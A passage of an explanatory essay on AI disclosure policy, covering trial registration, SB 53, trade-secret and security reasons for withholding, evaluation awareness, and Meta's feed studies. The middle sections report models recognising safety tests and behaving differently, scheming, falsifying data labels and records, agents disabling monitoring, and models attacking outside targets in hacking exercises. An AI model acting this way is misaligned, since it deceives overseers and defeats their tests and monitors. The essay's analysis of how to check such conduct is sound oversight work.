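The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, or 51%. Journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, three appeared with their disappointing results, and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have found this share of positive trials:

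(37 + 11) / (37 + 3 + 11) = 48/51 ≈ 94%

To find the other 23 trials, the doctor needed a list made before the results came in. Reading the 51 articles more carefully would not have revealed them. Turner and colleagues also used the FDA's files to compare each article with the trial's original plan, and found 11 trials that journals had presented too favourably.

Each drug did better than a placebo in the FDA's own data, but selective publication made the drugs look about a third more effective in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the bad results or journals had declined to print them, though the effect on doctors was the same either way.

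Registering trials publicly may also change what researchers report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), studied large trials funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things also changed over those years, such as the standard of the comparison treatments, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

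### Whether any AI duty does the same

None of the four sets of rules requires developers to register every test before running it. Under SB 53, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. A developer that ran ten tests and described nine could call that a summary, and readers would have no full list of tests to check it against. The omission might violate the ban on misleading statements, but nobody could enforce the ban without finding out about the tenth test.

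The EU comes closest. Developers that follow the code send their full model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Its staff can compare a report with the system card and see whether the developer left out the worst results, but they can't see tests left out of both documents. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison the way Turner and colleagues did, because the AI Office doesn't publish the reports.

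Illinois's audits may help from 2028. If a developer promises ten tests in its framework, an auditor checking compliance should notice that one is missing. The auditor would have much less to check against if the developer promised only "suitable" testing.

A real register would require developers to file a plan with an authority, listing each test, the model version, the scoring method and the result that would cause concern. After the release, they would have to submit every result, publicly or under seal. Singh and colleagues made a similar proposal for Chatbot Arena, which was to publish every variant's score permanently.

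AI is a harder case than medicine for two reasons. Developers run too many tests during training to register them all, though the duty could cover only those on which a developer bases its decision to release. The more serious problem is that a developer can run a test in an afternoon, look at the score, and then register the test as though it hadn't started. A drug company can't easily run a trial on several hundred patients in secret before registering it.

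The authority could reduce this problem by choosing some of the tests itself and keeping the questions secret until the tests are run. That would also stop a developer from registering only tests it designed to be easy, which a list of planned tests can't prevent.

### Why mandated disclosure often disappoints

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data. These include AB 2013, a separate Californian law under which developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets they used. The paper, co-written by Ho, who commented on the OpenAI lawsuit, identifies three mistaken assumptions behind such laws.

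The disclosure that legislators require can fail to serve its intended purpose, though they tend to assume it will succeed. Shen and colleagues call this shortfall a specification gap. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a developer trained its image generator on her drawings. AB 2013 requires the developer to say whether its data includes copyrighted material, but a "yes" wouldn't tell her whether her drawings were used. She would need a way to look up a particular drawing, which the law doesn't provide.

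Disclosure rules leave what has been called an enforcement gap, because requiring a disclosure doesn't ensure that it is accurate. Outsiders can sometimes test whether a model learned from a particular document. It is much harder to show that a developer's list of training documents is complete, because testers would have to guess which ones were missing. A model can also retain a passage without ever reproducing it. Nobody can find out by questioning a model whether the people in its data gave their consent, or whether the company paid its data workers what it claims.

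Shen and colleagues suggest that enforcement may have to start with complaints from workers or suppliers who know that a statement is false. If so, SB 53's whistleblower protections could be as valuable as the reports it requires. The Act forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and it lets those employees sue over retaliation themselves.

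Finally, an accurate disclosure may change nothing. A developer can comply fully and keep collecting data as before, and the public may understand its practices no better. Shen and colleagues call this an impact gap or outcome gap. They want better-designed duties, backed by research on verification, rather than abandoning transparency.

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that laws requiring companies to inform consumers rarely help people make better decisions. Most people don't read the disclosures, and many who do can't use them. A single disclosure may be too long to absorb, and even short ones add up, because someone who borrows money, sees a doctor and installs an app in one day gets separate disclosures for each. Legislators like these laws because they seem cheap and offend few people, but the laws can distract legislators from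 measures that would work better.

This is a strong objection to relying on notices for tenants. If a law required the housing chatbot to display four pages about its training, a tenant with 30 days to save her home would probably skip them. The objection is weaker against SB 53, whose reports are mainly useful to specialists and officials, who read such documents as part of their job and can warn everyone else.

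*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that legislators need before they write stricter rules. On this view, the Act can succeed even if no consumer reads the reports. Ziosi and colleagues also accept that California has to become better able to check companies' claims and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the paper's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, while another writer now works for the Californian office that receives the reports.

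### A short label or broader duties

Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, argues for requiring much less. Perault writes for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and has a financial interest in keeping their legal costs down. The proposed label would list:

- the date when the model's knowledge ends, and the date of its release;
- the languages it supports;
- where the company has its headquarters;
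- links to the terms of service;
- scores on well-established standard tests.

Perault's economic argument is that a large company can have its lawyers handle a disclosure law, while a start-up has to take engineers away from their work. Different rules in 50 states would make this worse. The argument is sound for laws that cover companies of every size, but the heaviest duties in the state laws on frontier models apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

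The constitutional argument is harder to dismiss. US courts have generally allowed the government to compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. Perault cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against California. One involved a law requiring companies to assess risks to children, and the court found that the First Amendment limits mandatory reports even when they go only to the government. The other involved a law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated disputed kinds of content. Perault expects courts to treat forecasts of AI risk the same way.

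If that is right, a duty to list tests and scores may be safer than a duty to predict catastrophes. A developer can state as fact that its model got 56% right on a virology test with 322 questions, but whether the model poses an acceptable risk is a matter of opinion. A duty to list tests and scores would also do more to counter selective disclosure.

The label itself would do little to counter selective disclosure. Most of its entries are facts that developers already publish willingly, and several resemble the basic items in the model reports that state laws require. It would help a customer find a model that supports Portuguese, but it wouldn't reveal that a developer had found its agents leaving a sandbox.

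Supporters of broader duties disagree about how far those duties should go. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported instead that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 and that the state had traded away safety and liability provisions. Illinois has gone further by adding audits, though its law drew support from both industry and safety campaigners.

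The length of a required disclosure should depend on its purpose. A customer choosing between products needs a few comparable facts, but an auditor looking for a missing test needs the whole list of tests, because a short label would leave out the evidence that one is missing.

### Good reasons to withhold, and how far they reach

A developer can have good reasons to resist even a well-designed duty. Each covers some kinds of information much better than others.

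A full description of how a company monitors its models would help an attacker avoid the monitoring. This risk justifies keeping the method private, but it seldom justifies withholding the number of times the method failed. The security reason also weakens with time, because describing a flaw is much less dangerous once the company has fixed it everywhere. A company that withholds something on security grounds could therefore name a date when it will reconsider.

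A company may need to withhold some biological results indefinitely to prevent misuse, because a software update doesn't make instructions for a more dangerous pathogen safe to publish. The company can usually still publish the conclusion and the score.

**Trade secrets.** xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument from the complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* adds that the company also objected to compelled speech. A rival could learn something from a detailed list of data sources, but it would learn far less from a broad summary and, as Cofone and Strandburg argue, little from error rates.

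**Test contamination.** If a developer publishes its test questions, they may end up in the training data for later models, which can then answer from memory. Suppose a model could work out 40% of the answers on a virology test but has memorised the answers to half the questions. Its expected score is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The developer would then greatly overestimate the model's skill. In a safety test, the developer could underestimate the risk, because a model might have memorised the right behaviour for the published examples and still fail on new ones. This is a strong reason to keep questions private, but it doesn't justify hiding how many there are or what the model scored. A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the questions, before it runs the test. An auditor who later sees the questions can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody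 has changed them.

A company that reports its failures gives its critics evidence that they would not get from a less open rival. Much of California's case against OpenAI comes from the company's own disclosures, including the count of 80 incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's announcement that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

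If the most candid company ends up in court first, its rivals have a reason to investigate less, since they can't disclose what they never recorded. But a rule protecting every company that admitted its failures would let a reckless one avoid responsibility by publishing a report. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled people, and candour about other matters wouldn't excuse that.

US pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it in confidence to a system run by NASA. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly reduce penalties for near misses that developers report promptly, while keeping full penalties for harm and concealment. Requiring every developer to report would also make reporting less risky for each of them.

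### Three questions about an omission

A company that withholds results because they are embarrassing can cite the same reasons as one that withholds them because they are dangerous to publish. Outsiders can't read the withheld material to tell which is the case, but they can ask how the company handled it.

- *Did the company announce the omission?* Readers who know that something is missing can ask about it and adjust their conclusions.
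- *Who decided to leave it out?* A company judging its own embarrassing result has a conflict of interest that a judge or regulator doesn't.
- *Can a cleared outsider check it?* This means someone whom the company or a court trusts with secrets, but who is free to report that the reason is false.

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its framework or a model report must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. It must also keep the original for five years. But the developer decides what to redact, and nobody has to review that decision unless the state investigates.

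The METR and Redwood report does well on the first and third questions. OpenAI chose what to cut, but the investigators had seen the material and could tell readers about any cuts that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki fails on all three questions.

Two summaries of the Illinois law disagree about which version of the audit reports state authorities receive. *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* states that they receive the full reports, while National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* states that they receive a redacted version. If officials get only the redacted version, they can't easily tell whether the company removed a trade secret or a failed test.

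If even announcing an omission would alert attackers to an unpatched flaw, the company could tell a regulator at once and the public later.

The questions would lead the housing vendor to make a different announcement. It could say that it ran ten tests and is publishing nine, because the tenth used real tenants' letters about eviction. It could let an auditor chosen by the city read the letters and the chatbot's answers. If the auditor reported that the chatbot usually got the deadline wrong, the city could stop it from answering eviction questions, and the letters would stay private.

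## When the tested system affects the evidence about itself

Suppose the housing vendor published every test, transcript and internal email about the chatbot, unedited. The city could still reach the wrong conclusion, because the chatbot itself affects some of this evidence.

The chatbot could affect the evidence about itself in three ways. It might behave differently in tests than it does with tenants. It might have written some of the records, such as the notes that staff read instead of whole conversations. And if there are too many conversations for people to read, the city will have to use an AI system to read them, perhaps the same one.

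### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the city thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is unsafe, and then the chatbot passes a safety test. A safe chatbot passes this test 95% of the time. An unsafe one that can't recognise tests passes 20% of the time. The chance that a chatbot that passed is unsafe is then

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

Now suppose that an unsafe chatbot recognises half of all tests and behaves like a safe one whenever it does. It passes 57.5% of the time (half of 95% plus half of 20%), and the chance that a passing chatbot is unsafe rises to 6.3%. If it recognises every test, it passes as often as a safe chatbot does, so the city learns nothing from the result and the chance stays at 10%.

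The vendor would truthfully report a pass in all of these cases. The city might ask for ten tests instead of one, but whether that helps depends on why the chatbot recognises them.

| What an unsafe chatbot recognises | Chance that it is unsafe after one pass | After ten passes out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 2.3% | Almost zero |
| Half of all tests, at random | 6.3% | 0.07% |
| Every test for half of unsafe chatbots, none for the rest | 6.3% | 5.3% |
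| Every test | 10% | 10% |

If an unsafe chatbot recognizes tests only by chance, it will eventually fail to recognize one and fail that test. But if some unsafe chatbots can recognize any test the vendor's engineers write, repeated testing will catch only the others. The figure in the third row never falls below about 5.3%, however many tests the vendor runs.

### What developers report about evaluation awareness

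Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can be missing from what the model writes, and a model that does mention the test may not act any differently.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the first of these abilities inside six models. Using each model's internal activity, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it isn't confined to American developers' models.

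By 2025, researchers had evidence that models can behave differently when they know they are being tested. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research trained models such as o3 to avoid scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that nobody gave them. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the training cut deceptive behaviour from about 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers showed that models schemed less when they recognised a test, so this may explain part of the improvement. OpenAI now acknowledges that test awareness has influenced alignment tests, citing work on o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

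Developers have since reported more test awareness in their models. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described this awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". In the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

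It is hard to compare the rates that developers publish because they count different things.

| Model and setting | What counted as awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replays of real coding tasks | Written reasoning that showed awareness | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, the same tasks | The same | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests at maximum reasoning effort | The same | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signs of awareness, linked to a choice the model made | 43% |

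The first three figures come from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Astra was about five times as likely to show evaluation awareness in Apollo's tests as in the replays, which suggests that the setting matters at least as much as the model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless developers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

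The figure for Mythos 5.2 looks the most worrying at first because it covers only cases where awareness seems to have affected what the model did. The comparable figure for Opus 5 was 32%. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The audits make the model look too safe if it mostly became more cautious, and too dangerous if it mostly became careless because it thought nothing was at stake.

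Anthropic tried to measure how Opus 4.6 behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising one. According to the passage of the system card that thezvi quotes, the model then cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while most other results barely changed. One reading is that Opus 4.6 behaves somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also suggested that considering whether it is being tested might be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real customers. Outsiders can't settle this by repeating the experiment, because it requires access to the model's internals.

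A small experiment by an outside researcher gives more direct evidence about a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment covers a single task, so it doesn't show how Fable 5.2 reacts to tests in general.

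*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. If that holds widely, a high rate of such statements is less alarming than it looks. But the same paper notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

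Developers and testers usually qualify their results rather than withdraw them. OpenAI writes that a test in which the model reasons about its grading can be treated like a contaminated test, one whose questions the model had seen in training. In three days with Astra, Apollo found much less misconduct than in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But because Astra recognised the tests so often, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. A reader who saw only the falsification rates would have missed this useful warning.

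### When awareness makes a model look worse

On 3 November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study comparing how six models responded to warnings and barriers in a safety test with how they responded in similar situations from real coding work. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The worked example assumes the opposite, that a model behaves better once it recognises a test.

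The models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when their written reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material. In the latter case, they presumably mistook the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only roughly and that six models is a small sample.

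Mistakes like these make a failed test less informative. In the housing example, a chatbot that can't recognise tests and fails one has a 64% chance of being unsafe. If safe chatbots misunderstood the test so often that only half of them passed, that chance would drop to 15%. Such mistakes can affect a ranking of models less than a verdict on one model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with higher scores on the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use.

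The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem interpreting its tests of Astra. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where the internet seemed to be accidentally available. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked this out, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. But a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage, and the institute points out that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

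### Records that the system writes

Suppose the housing chatbot writes a one-line note after each conversation, and city staff read only the notes. "Told tenant the deadline for appeal" is accurate whether the chatbot said 30 days or 60. An engineer could search 20,000 such notes and find no sign that the chatbot had given a wrong deadline. The chatbot was asked only for a summary, and it left out the number that mattered without falsifying anything.

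AI systems sometimes write false records. Infobae reports that OpenAI's own audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. After the Hugging Face breach, METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and judged them easy to spot.

The team also looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but it acknowledged that it couldn't rule them out. It would have found only crude examples if there were no others, or if its checks caught only the crude ones. This uncertainty doesn't affect the main findings very much, because the message board provided a second record of the agents' activity, and the team saw no successful attempt to edit or delete the board's entries.

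Developers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something, but this is another record that the model produces itself. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI judged this reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour and flagged 34 serious cases for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to write down incriminating information.

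So some of the 53% drop in flags could come from less revealing reasoning. For Astra to be no better than Sol, the share of serious misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitor catches would have to have fallen by more than half. That would be a big decline, and OpenAI's other tests also showed fewer violations, so Astra probably did improve, though not necessarily by 53%.

Good records can also help a developer correct its own results. Anthropic revised its system card for Opus 4.6 after an improved check found 14 more cases in which the model had solved web-research problems in ways the test hadn't intended. The two affected scores each fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Anthropic could make the correction because it had kept the transcripts.

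### When an AI system reads the evidence

METR's team couldn't have read its roughly 1,300 transcripts itself in six days. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The model GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Copies of Sol made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR gives three reasons why relying on it limits the findings.

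The first is ordinary error. Sol made mistakes and poor judgements that the team didn't catch for some time, and it often failed to highlight the most important findings. The team thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Sol also tended to take the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The team worried that this made the agents' reasoning and deception sound more excusable, or their teamwork more impressive, than they really were. This affects the anecdotes in the report, because Sol selected and summarised many of them and the team couldn't always read far enough into a transcript to verify what had happened.

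Finally, Sol might have misled the investigators deliberately. Other copies of the model had cooperated with agents on work they knew was forbidden, and reading about this might have made Sol more likely to join in. The team noticed no lies but wasn't confident it would have noticed them.

The risk is greatest for claims about what the transcripts don't contain. If Sol reported that no agent had done a certain thing, confirming that would mean reading all the transcripts, whereas if it quoted an agent as planning an attack, someone could look up the passage.

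Developers use AI readers in their own reports too. To check whether its simulated coding tasks were realistic, OpenAI showed Sol each simulated run alongside the real one and asked which looked real, although Sol was also one of the two models being compared in the simulation.

Anthropic has a related problem in measuring how much of its research AI now does. Its *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't answer this question and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

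The measured share of work that Claude led can be wrong even if Claude isn't lying. Suppose Claude led 200 of 1,000 pieces of work, and the rater gets one in ten wrong. The rater would correctly identify 180 of the 200 and wrongly add 80 of the other 800, giving 260, or 26% instead of the true 20%. A rater from the same model family might also use the same standard as Claude for what counts as leading, or give Claude's contributions too much credit.

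Rater error is less likely to explain the rise since February. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of other people's work would have produced a figure of about 10% in February, even if Claude had led nothing. Anthropic reported under 1%, so error could explain the rise only if the rater had become much less accurate in six months. The increase is therefore probably real, though the exact level is uncertain.

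Human analysis isn't automatically better. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. METR could find this mistake because the survey had few enough answers for an outsider to check.

### Checks, and what each leaves open

People can check a sample of an AI reader's work. If they pick 50 of 1,300 transcripts at random, read them fully and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the AI misread no more than about 6% of the transcripts. That could still be roughly 75 transcripts, and one of them could contain the most important event. The sample also has to include transcripts in which the AI reader found nothing, because checking only the passages it selected would reveal its false alarms but not its omissions. METR's team tried to check passages by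 hand and found that many made little sense without a lot of context.

Investigators can also use several models from different developers. If three models each miss 20% of incidents and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same incident less than 1% of the time. But if half of each model's misses are incidents too subtle for any of them to detect, all three will miss about 10% of incidents, and their agreement will make investigators too confident. Models trained on similar text may well miss the same incidents in this way. A company might also refuse to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

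A developer can protect its records from later alteration by keeping them on a separate system that the model can't change. This system can be simple. For example, the city could save the housing chatbot's conversations to a city server as they happen, instead of relying on the chatbot's notes. But secure storage doesn't correct a misleading note or recover an action that the system never recorded. It also preserves the model's written reasoning without showing whether that reasoning was complete.

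More realistic tests are the most direct way to address models' awareness of being tested. OpenAI built its simulation from real tasks, and when Sol had to pick out the real run, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give about 50%. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that Sol had trouble telling the runs apart, and a more capable model might not. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

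Realism can also make a test dangerous, as several of the hacking tests of 2026 showed. Testers who leave a real connection to the outside world in place may harm someone, but if they simulate that world instead, the model may notice the simulation.

Developers can avoid the problem of imitation by watching what models do in ordinary use. But serious misconduct may be too rare to observe, or may occur only in situations that haven't come up yet. OpenAI therefore also uses AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. These agents can find failures that a fixed test would miss. OpenAI notes, however, that the results depend on how much access and computing power the agents get, and don't show how often the failures occur in practice. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has also begun a four-month assessment inside OpenAI, which will examine,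 among other things, whether the company would detect a model working against it.

The housing chatbot is one of the easier systems to test realistically. The city could pay people to ask about eviction deadlines through the public website, using the wording of real tenants' letters, and to keep their own copies of the answers. The chatbot would have few clues that they weren't tenants, and a housing lawyer could check the answers without using AI. Nobody can safely run an equally realistic test of whether a model would attack another company's servers.

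## When the public learns about a system through the system

Suppose a newspaper reports that a housing chatbot gives tenants the wrong eviction deadlines. A tenant who hasn't seen the report asks the chatbot whether she can rely on it. It replies, accurately, that it did well on all nine kinds of question the vendor tested. She might trust this more than she would the same claim in an advertisement.

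Many people get their news through a system that selects it for them, such as a social media feed, a summary above search results, or a chatbot. When the news is about that system or its owner, the company can influence coverage that doesn't appear to come from it. A press release carries the company's name, and anyone can compare it with what others have written, but a feed consists mostly of other people's posts, so it looks like a view of the outside world. Each user also gets a different feed, so a missing post is hard to notice.

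This influence has limits because most people have other sources. It is probably strongest on subjects they wouldn't think to look up elsewhere, which for many would include the record of their chatbot's developer.

### Studying Facebook from the inside

During the 2020 US election, Meta worked with academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker on the largest project to study how feeds affect their users. The experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Only Meta could change the feeds of randomly chosen users, so no outsider could have run the experiments alone.

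Meta paid for the project but not for the academics' time. The academics had the final say over the text, and Meta could not block a result. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), the researchers received platform-wide data only as totals, to protect users' privacy, and Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

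*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the experiments. For three months, Facebook showed some of 23,377 volunteers fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36% of what these volunteers saw, compared with 54% in the control group. None of eight measures of attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The study was large enough to rule out all but small average effects.

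Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises the project's other experiments, which reached similar conclusions about attitudes.

| Change | What else happened | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of Facebook's own ranking | Over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook; almost half as much uncivil content | No significant change |
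| No reshared posts | Less political news, and less from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
| Payment to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks | People who left Facebook knew slightly less about recent news | No significant change |

These results are good evidence that a few months of a different feed would not have made American voters much less hostile to each other. They are weaker evidence about what years of using Facebook had already done. The experiments also changed the feeds of individual volunteers while their friends' feeds stayed the same, so they can't show what would happen if Facebook changed its ranking for everyone. And because they focused on politics, we can't tell from them whether the feed treats news about Meta itself differently.

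### Independence by permission

The project had an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who sat in on about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called its independence "independence by permission", and concluded that the project should not be a model for future work with companies.

Wagner explained this judgement to Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, but they couldn't explore the data on their own computers. Meta also refused to let them invent new Facebook features and test whether these reduced polarisation. This refusal seems inconsistent with the short list of permitted reasons for rejecting a design, unless Meta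 counted new engineering work as impractical.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything else. In one episode that fits this description, Meta refused to give a team of academics data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another team was using a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

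Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first. They told Wagner they expected these papers to be the least likely to show large effects. The papers were also the quickest to complete, so there was an innocent reason for the order, and the academics agreed to it. But the first headlines were about a lack of effects, while a broader paper on what information circulated on Facebook came later.

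When the papers came out in July 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to research showing "little evidence" that Meta's platforms "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed the platforms were the only cause. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* complains that much of the news coverage nevertheless echoed the company's line. The academics' control over their papers did not extend to how Meta described them publicly.

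### The feed that changed during the study

The feed experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed, known as "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The control groups, which were supposed to use the ordinary Facebook feed, therefore spent part of the study on a version with less misinformation than usual.

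Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate set of Facebook data and outside ratings of news sites to estimate how much difference this made. From early November until March 2021, untrustworthy sites' share of all news views was about 24% lower than usual.

This particularly affects the finding, in the paper on newest-first feeds, that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the newest-first one. If the newest-first share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1. A rough calculation shows how much untrustworthy content the ranked feed might have contained without the emergency measures.

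- If the measures cut the share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would otherwise have been 59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78. The ranked feed's advantage would have been 22%.
- If they did so only from 3 November, they covered 51 of the 91 days. The share would otherwise have been about 68, and the advantage 32%.

The two papers define untrustworthy sources differently, so these figures are only a guide. Under both assumptions, Facebook's normal ranking still kept out more untrustworthy content than a newest-first feed did, but the difference was smaller than readers of the original paper would have thought.

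The original researchers stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the newest-first feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different ranking might give different results. Meta said it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner took a middle position, saying that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the project's researchers hadn't discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. *Science* decided that the paper needed no correction but published an editorial to alert people citing it to the problem, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

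Meta had an obvious reason to change the feed during a disputed election, and there is no evidence that it did so to influence the study. However, Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company that knows it is being studied could deliberately change its feed to influence the results. Unlike researchers, who have to register their plans in advance, platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms.

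Readers still can't reconstruct what the control group saw. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, notes that only 12 of the 63 measures are publicly described, and only because someone leaked a memo that Jackson had helped write with other congressional investigators. Facebook withdrew some of the measures within weeks and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In a December 2024 study, the project's own researchers found that views of the most widely shared misinformation collapsed in the two weeks before the election, which suggests that some measures took effect before November.

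### Losing a way to check

Bagchi and colleagues could check the study because Meta had given researchers another dataset. Meta has not updated it since 2022, so nobody can use it to repeat the check for a later election.

Outsiders lost a better-known tool in August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle. Journalists and researchers had used it to see which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were attracting the most likes, comments and shares. Meta fairly argued that CrowdTangle was misleading because it counted reactions rather than views, and said that the replacement, the Meta Content Library, holds fuller data. But researchers have to apply for access to the library, and most commercial newsrooms weren't eligible. Reporters who could once look up a post in minutes now often needed an academic partner.

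In July 2026, a team led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin reported another experiment from the 2020 project. The experiment removed posts by repeat sources of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. None of the ten outcomes the team tracked on each platform changed. Posts from these sources made up 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, though 23% of users received nearly 80% of them.

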